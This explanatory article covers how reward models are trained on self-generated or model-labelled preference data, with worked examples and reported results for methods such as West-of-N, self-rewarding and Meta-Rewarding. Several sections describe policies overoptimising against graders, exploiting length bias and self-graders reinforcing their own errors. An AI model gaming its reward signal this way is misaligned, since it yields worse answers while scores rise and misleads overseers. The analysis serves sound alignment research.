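# Self-play as a source of training data for reward models, and the feedback loops it can create

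## What a reward model is and what self-play means for it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number for how good the answer is. Developers train it on human judgments and then use it in place of people, because the next stage of training requires scoring far more answers than people could read. The language model being trained in that stage is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT.

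Self-play originally meant a program improving at a game by playing against itself. In language-model training, the term covers schemes in which a model makes its own training data, either by taking several roles (writing the prompt, answering it, judging the answer) or by competing with copies or earlier versions of itself. Some of these schemes make data for a reward model, and others have the policy grade its own outputs instead of using a separate reward model. They save human labour but raise the question of what happens to a mistake when one training round's output becomes the next round's input.

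### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, a method that much later work modifies. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers for each of some 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To build the reward model, OpenAI took a fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer (the part that picks the next word) and trained the rest to output a single number.

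The link between that number and a human choice is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer a scores 1.5 and answer b scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge would pick a 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked a and 1.31 if the judge picked b.

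The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score from the same model. The labels also limit what the network can learn. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted choices with 72% accuracy for the contractors whose labels they were trained on and 70% for other contractors. The models therefore predicted a contractor's choices roughly as well as another contractor would, including choices that reflect shared tastes.

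### Optimising against the score

If the algorithm simply maximised the score, the policy would soon write answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

objective = average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy before this stage. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference would rarely produce. The coefficient λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

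The failure that the penalty guards against is overoptimisation, in which further training keeps raising the grader's score while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a stand-in for people, since human verdicts at every step would have cost too much. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the small models, and watched the gold score. It rose, peaked and then fell, even as the small model's score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

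R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gain and β the later decline. Gao and colleagues illustrate the decline with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the reward model scores length itself, and the policy goes on lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.

The KL penalty helped less in their runs than its reputation suggests. It acted like early stopping: the policy moved less far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. On this evidence, the penalty limits the damage a flaw in the grader can do but doesn't fix the flaw.

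How far a policy can safely move from its starting point depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The formula closely fit their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Because of the logarithm, going from 300,000 comparisons, their largest dataset, to 3 million would raise the attainable gain by only about 9% on the simplest reading of the formula.

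Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, in which an answer's score is the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. DPO is still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality.

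### Why developers want data from models

Paying people for ten times as many labels is hard to justify if the gain is small. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference label at about $1 to more than $10, and that of a model label at less than one cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) had already estimated that model labels were more than ten times cheaper. In that paper, human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on model labels to those of a baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often.

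Besides price, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to use a model's labels instead of human ones. Expert annotators are scarce, and human feedback may stop being informative once a model matches its supervisors in some field. The second reason suggests that human labels will help less on hard problems, but it does not show that the model's labels are correct. People cannot easily check those labels either, since someone who cannot check a long proof will also struggle to check a model's verdict on it.

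Lambert describes human preference data as noisy with little bias, and model-generated data as biased with little noise. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as one towards confident-sounding answers. Aouad and colleagues' formula assumes that labels reflect the true reward, with or without random noise, so it doesn't guarantee that a million model labels with a shared bias will be as useful as a million human ones.

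Such labels usually come from LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model receives a prompt, one or more answers and written grading instructions, and returns a score or a choice. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used this method before the name was common. The Anthropic team showed a model two answers to a provocative prompt and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and asked which answer was less harmful. The model's probabilities for the two options became the label. The team mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and optimised the policy against it.

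Bai and colleagues did all of this in a single pass, with a fixed reward model, and left updating it with new AI feedback to future work. Policies that trained too long still overoptimised, so a policy can exploit a reward model even without repeated rounds of feedback and training. Some policies became overly harsh in answering harmful prompts, and some attached stock reassurance to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

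### Games have rules, answers need a judge

A chess program that plays against itself does not need a reward model to determine who won, because the rules of chess give every game a correct result, even when both sides play terribly. The standard for winning stays the same however much the players change.

No such rule determines which of two condolence letters is better, but some language tasks come close to a game. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes rule-based checkers that run tests on a program or compare the result of a calculation with a known answer. These checkers need a problem with an accessible answer or specification, and many check only the end of a solution, so they give little guidance on the steps in between.

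In tasks where no fixed rules settle the result, as they do in chess, a grader has to judge the answers. The grader may be a separate reward model, a prompted judge or a rule that rewards agreement among several answers. Liu and colleagues find that many reward models generalise unreliably when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes. This is a particular problem for self-play because a reward model trained on the policy's early answers may misjudge its later ones, whereas the rules of chess apply to every game.

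### Who supplies the data, and what happens to the grader

Methods differ in which parts of the training data come from a model. Nearly all of them, including ordinary RLHF, use a model to generate the answers. Fewer use one to generate the prompts, which has the less obvious effect of letting the model determine which questions the grader has to judge. Using a model to generate the labels is a larger step, because the labels set the standard of quality.

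Methods also differ in what happens to the grader while the policy trains. Developers may freeze the grader or retrain it between rounds on new labels. Adversarial training retrains it on new pairs that include answers the previous version scored too highly. The grader may also be the same network as the policy. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to write answers and score them.

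| Method | Prompts | Answers | Labels | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, one pass (Ouyang and colleagues) | people | model | people | frozen |
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | people and a model | model | a model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | frozen |
| Repeated RLHF (Gao and colleagues) | people | model | people, afresh each round | retrained |
| Self-rewarding training (Yuan and colleagues) | mostly a separate, fixed model | policy | policy | same network as the policy |

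When the grader is frozen, only the policy can change. It may come to exploit the grader's flaws heavily, but those flaws don't change, so a developer who finds one can measure how much each version of the policy exploited it.

Retraining the reward model can also change the standard it applies. Fresh human labels should move that standard towards what people want, but labels from the reward model itself, or from a related model, can move it towards the reward model's earlier mistakes, and the training score will not show which has happened. If the same network writes and grades the answers, an update meant only to improve the answers also changes the weights that do the grading. A score of 4 out of 5 in the third round may then mean something different from the same score in the first, so a rising average is weak evidence of better answers.

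### Feedback loops

A feedback loop exists when errors in one round change the data or labels of the next. Researchers can test for one by comparing two training runs that are identical except for a known error planted in the first round of one run, such as labels that favour long answers slightly more than people do. If the second round's data or labels differ between the runs by more than chance would produce, there is a feedback loop.

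The loop damps the error if the difference shrinks from round to round, and amplifies it if the difference grows. Suppose the planted error makes labels favour the longer answer 4 percentage points too often. A loop that halves this excess each round reduces it to 2 points and then 1, while a loop that multiplies it by 1.5 raises it to 6 and then 9. The ratio may not stay constant in real loops, and the same loop may damp some errors and amplify others.

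Repeated RLHF with fresh human labels is the standard example of damping. Gao and colleagues calculated what their curve implies if developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. The final gold score rises by β × d × log k. The gain comes entirely from reducing the β term, which they attribute mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. This is what one would expect if each new batch of labels covers the kinds of answers the policy has just begun to give. They did not test this experimentally, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

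Without people, the same setup offers no such assurance. A closed loop is a feedback loop in which no new labels or checks come from outside the model. A loop can be automated without being closed. Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement rules out continuing human annotation but allows outside verifiers and teacher models. Test results for a program can also correct a grader much as a person would.

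Answers can grow longer with every round because of an amplifying loop, or because the policy is still adapting to a frozen grader with a constant preference for length. To separate the two cases, a developer can keep a fixed set of old answers and have each round's grader compare them again. If the preferences among those answers change, the grader's standard has changed. Determining whether its judgment has improved requires ground truth, meaning a check independent of the model, such as a known answer, a program run or a human verdict.

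## Reward models that label their own training pairs

A reward model trained on a modest number of human preference pairs can already compare answers that no person has read. Self-training turns those comparisons into more training data. For a separate reward model, it works as follows:

1. Train a reward model, the teacher, on human preference pairs.
2. Collect answers to prompts that have no labels, usually by sampling from the policy.
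3. Use the teacher to mark one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected.
4. Discard pairs whose labels look unreliable.
5. Train a new reward model, the student, on the remaining pairs, usually together with the human ones.

The student reward model can then be the teacher in another round. It stays separate from the policy, so a developer can freeze it and use it in ordinary RLHF.

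The teacher's labels contain no information about human preferences that the teacher lacked, and a student that reproduced all of them would be a copy. The student can improve on the teacher if the filter keeps pairs on which the teacher is right more often than usual, or if the new answers resemble the policy's writing more than the human-labelled answers do. It may also avoid some of the teacher's mistakes, since mistakes that follow no pattern are hard to learn.

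### West-of-N

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) filters preference pairs through its choice of answers. For each prompt, it samples N answers from the policy and pairs the one the teacher ranks best with the one it ranks worst. This leaves out the answers in between, which the teacher is most likely to put in the wrong order.

The teacher reads two answers side by side and picks one, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each answer alone. Comparing every pair among 64 answers would take 2,016 comparisons, so the researchers run a knockout tournament that takes 94. They first compare 32 random pairs, then match winners with winners and losers with losers until one answer remains in each group. The student scores answers one at a time, as reinforcement learning requires, and trains on equal numbers of human-labelled and self-labelled pairs.

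The most detailed results concern summaries of Reddit posts. The policy and the reward models were versions of T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. People had compared about 64,000 pairs of summaries. The researchers trained the teacher on half of these and used only the prompts from the other half for self-training.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on held-out human pairs | Win rate of its best-of-64 pick |
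|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus self-labelled random pairs (N = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best answer against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

For the last column, each reward model scored 64 answers from the policy. A separate model, trained on held-out human preferences, then compared the highest-scoring answer with a single ordinary answer.

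Plain self-training, with N = 2, did slightly worse than no self-training, so the benefit came from selecting the extremes. However, the side-by-side teacher had an accuracy of 72.5%, the same as the final student. Some of the gain over 70.9% may therefore come from transferring the teacher's existing accuracy to a model that reinforcement learning can use.

Pace and colleagues report that West-of-N helped at least as much as adding the other half of the human labels. They say this is because the human pairs often contained answers the policy would rarely write, whereas West-of-N pairs came from the policy itself. They also found gains with Gemma 2B, a smaller Google model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. The gains were smaller where the teacher was less accurate.

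The paper includes a guarantee. Suppose that for every possible pair, the teacher's predicted probability of a preference is within ε of the true probability. Then, as N grows without limit, the West-of-N pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The argument takes two steps:

- Some pair exists on which people would all agree, and the teacher gives it a probability of at least 1 − ε. The selected pair has the highest probability of all, so it also gets at least 1 − ε.
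- The true probability for the selected pair can be lower than the teacher's by another ε, which leaves 1 − 2ε.

With ε = 0.1, the guarantee is 80%. It is hard to rely on because it requires the teacher to be nearly right about every pair, including those with the odd answers that a search through many samples tends to turn up. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a search with a large N could exploit flaws in the teacher, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimisation, but Pace's group saw no downturn in performance up to N = 64.

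They also repeated the procedure, sampling new answers after each round of reinforcement learning and using the last student as the teacher. Accuracy on held-out human pairs fell back, while the best-of-64 picks improved. They conclude that the reward model was specialising in the policy's current answers, which the human pairs don't represent well. That is plausible, but the model judging the picks was trained on the same kind of human comparisons as the teacher, so the two may have similar biases. If so, the win rate could rise without an equal improvement in quality.

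### A worked example: the best and worst of eight

Suppose the teacher's score for each answer is the sum of the answer's true quality and a grading error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. If the teacher labels two random answers, it picks the better one 75% of the time.

If we keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers, their scores differ by about 4 units on average, and the higher-scoring one is better about 96% of the time. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half the gap.

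| | Random pair | Best and worst of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 75% | 96% |
| Average lead of the chosen answer in quality | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Average lead of the chosen answer in grading error | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Selection makes both leads about two and a half times as large, and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

The effect on the student depends on the kind of error. If the error is random, meaning nothing in the text predicts it, the student can't learn it. Only quality then consistently separates chosen from rejected answers, so the student does benefit from the cleaner labels.

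If the error is a consistent bias toward longer answers, the chosen answer is longer in 96% of the pairs, as often as it is better. Length therefore predicts the label as well as quality does. With enough data, the student will weight the two equally, as the teacher did, and its accuracy on random pairs will again be 75%. A developer who checked the training labels by hand would find 96% of them correct, even though the student had learned the teacher's full bias.

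Real teachers make both random errors and errors that come from a consistent bias. In the Reddit experiment, best-and-worst pairs worked better than random pairs, which suggests that a fair share of the teacher's error was random. The result doesn't show how much of the rest came from consistent bias.

### Self-Evolved Reward Learning

A developer can also label ordinary pairs and keep only those on which the reward model is confident. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, start with 15% of the human pairs available for reward-model training and hide the labels on the rest. The method writes no new answers. In each round the reward model gives every unlabelled answer a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the answer is good, and one of two rules selects the pairs for retraining:

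- **Clear cases:** one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
- **Finer distinctions:** the two scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad.

A pair scoring 0.95 and 0.60 fails the rule for clear cases but passes the rule for finer distinctions. The algorithm applies the clear-case rule first and switches to the other rule when too few pairs qualify. For the dialogue data, about 600 pairs were enough. If neither rule yields enough pairs, training stops. In the experiments, the first two rounds used clear cases and the third used finer distinctions.

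The thresholds for clear cases are loose enough that scores of 0.56 and 0.44 count as confident. The researchers tried thresholds as strict as 0.75 and 0.25, but the loosest ones gave the most consistent improvement.

On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between dialogue answers, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B rose from 56.9% accuracy to 68.56% after self-training. Training on all the human labels gave 70.45%. Mistral 7B rose from 56.01% to 68.1%, slightly above its full-data result of 67.97%. Across three base models and four datasets, the average gain was 7.9 percentage points. The gain was much smaller on Stack Overflow, a very large dataset where 15% of the labels was already enough. Llama 3 8B scored 69% there with either 15% or all of the labels, and 70.8% after self-training.

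The 15% figure, roughly 11,500 HH-RLHF pairs on the paper's stated split, understates the human contribution. Before training any reward model, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on answers that people had chosen in a separate 30% of the dataset, and those choices are also human preference labels.

Most of the improvement came in the first round, which added 4.5 points on average. The second round added the least of the three and lowered accuracy for Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues attribute the small second-round gain to the new pairs being similar to those the model had already learned from, so they switch to finer distinctions.

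That drop also counts against the paper's convergence proof. The proof assumes that the starting model beats chance and that its confident labels are right more than half the time, and concludes that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. But these assumptions allow a model with 70% accuracy to train on labels that are 55% correct, which could easily make it worse. The paper's discussion says that a rigorous analysis is still needed.

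The researchers trained policies only once, after the reward model had finished training, so they didn't test what happens when the policy's new answers feed back into the reward model. On MT-Bench, a set of dialogue questions, the Llama 3 8B policy won 30% of comparisons against a policy trained with the full-data reward model, lost 35.6%, and tied the rest. The Mistral 7B policy won 19%, lost 14.1%, and tied the rest.

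### What confidence filtering removes and what it keeps

When two answers have nearly the same score, a small random error can reverse their order, so confidence filtering discards these pairs. In the worked example, the label is right 69% of the time when the scores differ by 1 unit and 98% of the time when they differ by 4. Best-and-worst selection also avoids close pairs by picking answers whose scores are far apart.

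Neither filtering by the teacher's confidence nor checking its labels with a second reward model removes errors that the teacher makes confidently. If the teacher is biased towards long answers, it is most confident when the chosen answer is both better and much longer, so the filter favours the pairs that teach this bias. A second reward model trained on the same human labels is a weak check because it may have learned the same bias, which would then make the two models agree.

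Pace and colleagues found that keeping only the pairs the reward model labelled confidently improved their students, whereas earlier work on summarisation found that filtering human labels by confidence did harm. They suggest that a person's label is still informative when the choice is close. The reward model can learn that it was wrong about a pair from a person's label but not from its own, which is one reason to add new outside labels between rounds.

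Another option is to give the grader information that the policy lacks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anyprefer* that a model grading its own answers amplifies its biases, because the writer and the grader share weights. In their text experiments, GPT-4o ranked five answers from Llama 2 7B using web search and a separate reward model, and the best and worst answers became a pair for DPO. Search results can correct a factual error that both models would otherwise make. They are less useful against a bias toward long or confident answers, and GPT-4o also has its own biases.

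### Self-Taught Evaluators

A developer who doesn't trust the teacher's verdicts can decide which answer in a pair should be worse before generating it. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to train an LLM-as-a-judge, which writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers.

For each prompt, a language model writes a normal answer, which becomes the chosen one. It then writes a slightly different prompt and a good answer to that, which becomes the rejected one. If the original prompt asks how to scale a recipe from four people to six, for example, the altered one might ask about eight. The rejected answer is fluent and well organised but wrong for the original prompt. Asking the model directly for a bad answer worked less well, scoring 80.7 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.8 for altered prompts.

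The judge compares each pair up to 15 times. If at least one judgment picks the intended winner, the researchers add one such judgment, with its reasoning, to the training set. Otherwise they drop the pair. In each round, they fine-tune the original model on judgments from the latest judge.

"Self-Taught Evaluators" trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge using 20,582 human-written prompts and no human preference labels. The model's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 83.9 after one round of training and to 88.3 after five. Training the same model once on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 human-annotated examples, gave 85.6. The method was not entirely self-taught, since a different model, Mixtral 8x22B, wrote the answers and supplied the judgments for the first round.

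Agreement with people improved much less, from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench comparisons, with a dip to 77.5% in the fourth round. There may have been little room to improve, as GPT-4 reached only 79.1% on the same test. The RewardBench gain was uneven. The score for difficult chat pairs rose from 58.9 to 84.2, while the score for easy ones fell from 97.6 to 96.6. Training on answers that look good but miss the question may teach a judge to catch that fault without making it much better at ordinary comparisons.

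In this method the judge cannot reverse a label, but it influences which pairs are kept. Suppose it gets a hard pair right on only 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is 79%, so the pair will probably enter the training set, and the judge can learn from a pair it usually gets wrong. The same rule also admits bad labels. If the "worse" answer is actually better and the judge recognises this on 90% of attempts, there is still a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will produce an argument for the wrong label. Pairs that the judge gets wrong on every attempt never enter the training set, so its most consistent mistakes go uncorrected.

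Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, also fix the label first. Their method writes one answer and then instructs a model to produce a better or worse version, judged on named aspects such as accuracy and coverage. They describe the choice between methods as a trade-off. Grading two ordinary answers keeps the answers natural but introduces wrong labels. Writing an answer to fit a label reduces labelling errors but produces text that the policy might not write. For each pair, they measure the second effect with a ratio:

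weight = P(second answer | instruction to improve or worsen) / P(second answer | ordinary sampling)

A weight of 1 means that the instruction hasn't changed how often such an answer appears. The analysis assumes that the model makes an answer better when told to. If the model tends to lengthen answers when told to improve them, its writing introduces a bias toward length even if no grader makes a mistake.

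### Self-improving vision-language judges

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, extend this approach to judges that assess answers about images. One model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, writes the answers, spoils some of them and judges the results, without help from a stronger model. The researchers used 100,000 prompts and two ways of making pairs:

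- **Open-ended questions**, such as requests for captions: the model rewrites an answer with errors in it, for example by changing numbers, colours or positions. The altered answer is rejected.
- **Questions with short answers:** the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers are identical, the most common one is chosen and a different one is rejected.

A pair is kept only if the judge picks the intended winner whichever answer is shown first. This removes pairs that the judge got right only because it favours the first answer.

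The judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 0.383 to 0.538 over four rounds, with a dip to 0.488 in the third. Its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench rose from 0.499 to 0.539. On that test, it improved most on questions about image content, from 0.565 to 0.689, and barely improved on safety, from 0.317 to 0.329. The training pairs contained no deliberately harmful answers, so the judge could learn little about safety from them. Accuracy on one set of captions fell from 0.58 to 0.52, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a wider variety of images than in training. They also used these two benchmarks to decide when to stop, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

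The share of pairs that passed the filter grew from 19% to 43%. This could mean that the judge was improving, but it would also happen if the judge were only adapting to the kinds of errors the model inserts.

For short answers, Lin and colleagues also tried using the datasets' known answers to decide which response was correct. Surprisingly, majority voting produced better judges, by 8.6% on reasoning and 9.5% on image questions. This was partly because more majority-vote pairs passed the filter, and the advantage shrank when both sets were the same size. They also point out that a correct verdict can rest on poor reasoning, as when a judge in one of their examples concentrated on style and missed a transcription error. A filter that checks only the verdict keeps such reasoning as training data. Majority voting has the same weakness as confidence filtering, because if the model usually gets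 a type of question wrong, the wrong answer wins the vote.

| Method | Base model | Human preference data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West-of-N (Pace and colleagues) | T5-XXL, 11B | about 32,000 pairs | held-out Reddit summaries | 70.9% | 72.5% |
| Self-Evolved Reward Learning (Huang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | about 11,500 pairs, plus chosen answers for fine-tuning | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 56.9% | 68.56% |
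| Self-Taught Evaluators (Wang and colleagues) | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | none | RewardBench | 75.4 | 88.3 |
| Vision-language judges (Lin and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct | none | VL-RewardBench | 0.383 | 0.538 |

The tests differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable across rows. The base models date from 2024 or earlier, and a model that starts as a stronger judge might gain less.

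*Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) uses less outside supervision than earlier work. It trains a policy from prompts alone, without known solutions or an external reward model, and computes rewards from the policy's own sampled answers.

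## One model that writes the answers and grades them

In self-rewarding training, the policy grades its own answers instead of relying on a separate reward model. Yuan and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, saw this as an advantage because a grader that shares the policy's weights might improve during training, which a frozen reward model cannot do.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Their human data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with answers that people wrote and ranked. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 prompts with top-ranked answers and on 1,630 grading examples, each with an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. Open Assistant has no scores or justifications, so the researchers had a model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers write them, and kept those whose scores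 matched the human rankings.

Each round of self-rewarding then works as follows:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times, adding up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the pair drops out.
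5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model begins the next round.

| Model | Training data added | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,200 human-written answers | not reported | 65.1% | not reported |
| Iteration 1 | 1,630 grading examples | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Iteration 2 | 3,964 self-labelled pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
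| Iteration 3 | 6,942 self-labelled pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Iteration 1 is the fine-tuned model before any self-rewarding, so only the second and third iterations were trained on labels the model made itself.

The improvement varied by subject. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores out of 10, the average for writing, roleplay, science and the humanities rose from 8.55 to 9.10 between iterations 1 and 3, while the average for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 57.5% to 53.1%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

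### Where the better grading came from

The model's agreement with human rankings rose by 16.6 percentage points in total. Of those, 13.6 came from the grading examples, which humans had effectively filtered through their rankings, and 3.0 came from the two rounds of training on data the model made itself.

That smaller gain comes from a small test of 541 graded answers. At an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, that is about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs, so three percentage points is about 15 pairs. The paper gives no margin of error. In the last round, the share of perfect-scoring answers that people also ranked highest fell from 44.3% to 43.2%.

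The self-labelled pairs contained answers to ordinary prompts and no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model graded better because it had become better at following instructions in general, including grading instructions. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

They also ran the loop without the grading examples. The model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4s. Ties left only 541 pairs for the first self-labelled round and 429 for the second. The model still improved on the baseline, but much less than in the main experiment. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied self-rewarding to Mistral-7B, a model a tenth the size of Llama 2 70B, and similarly found that about 80% of its answers received a 4.

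The wording of the grading instructions also mattered. Before any training on grading examples, the baseline agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time when the instructions told it to add up points, but only 26.6% of the time when they described five quality levels and told it to pick one.

### Longer answers and the final evaluator

The average answer more than doubled in length between iterations 1 and 3. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval comparisons. Some of the rise in win rate may therefore be due to length, which the reported figures don't correct for.

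Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their results as preliminary. They ran three iterations in a single setting, used a language model as the final evaluator for several tests, and left open whether the method leads to reward hacking. They also compared answers to 50 prompts by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and found that later iterations had a larger lead over the baseline. This agrees with GPT-4's judgments, although 50 prompts is a small sample and people can also favour longer answers.

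### Meta-Rewarding adds a judge of judgments

Self-rewarding trains the model to write better answers but does not directly train it to grade better. If the grading stays the same while the answers adapt to it, the model may stop improving or learn to exploit the grader. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role to address this. The model writes answers as the actor, grades them as the judge, and compares its own judgments as the meta-judge.

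The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they first fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' grading data. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. The average grades determined the answer pairs, as in self-rewarding. To make training pairs for the judge, the researchers took these steps:

1. For each prompt, they selected the answer whose 11 scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it.
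2. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and picked the more accurate one.
3. A rating system like the one used in chess turned the results into a rating for each judgment.
4. The judgment with the highest rating became the chosen one, and the one with the lowest became the rejected one.

Step 3 corrects for the order in which the judgments are shown. If the judgment shown first wins 60% of comparisons, a win in the first position counts as 0.4 and a win in the second position counts as 0.6.

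This method takes a lot of computation, since each prompt requires 77 judgments and up to 110 comparisons between judgments. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists the amount of computation as an open problem, along with sensitivity to prompt wording and biases that the models share. Shared bias is especially likely here because the same network writes the answers, judges them and compares the judgments.

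### Length control

Meta-Rewarding also changes how answer pairs are chosen from the model's scores, to keep answers from growing longer each round. Let S_max and S_min be the highest and lowest scores among the seven answers, and let ρ be a number between 0 and 1.

- **Chosen answer:** the shortest answer scoring at least S_max − ρ(S_max − S_min).
- **Rejected answer:** the longest answer scoring at most S_min + ρ(S_max − S_min).

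Suppose the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4. Any answer scoring 4.4 or more can be chosen, so a 1,500-character answer that scores 4.5 is chosen over a 2,600-character answer that scores 4.8. The rejected answer is the longest one scoring 4.2 or less. When ρ is 0, the rule has no effect.

The researchers tested the rule in the fourth round of a self-rewarding run without a meta-judge. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 shortened the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, but the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length, rose from 34.7% to 35.8%. Some of the ordinary win rate had therefore come from longer answers.

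### What the third role contributed

Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% against GPT-4 Turbo. Four rounds of Meta-Rewarding raised it to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% after four rounds of self-rewarding with length control but no meta-judge.

| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | Agreement with people, self-rewarding | Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding |
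|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on grading data | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

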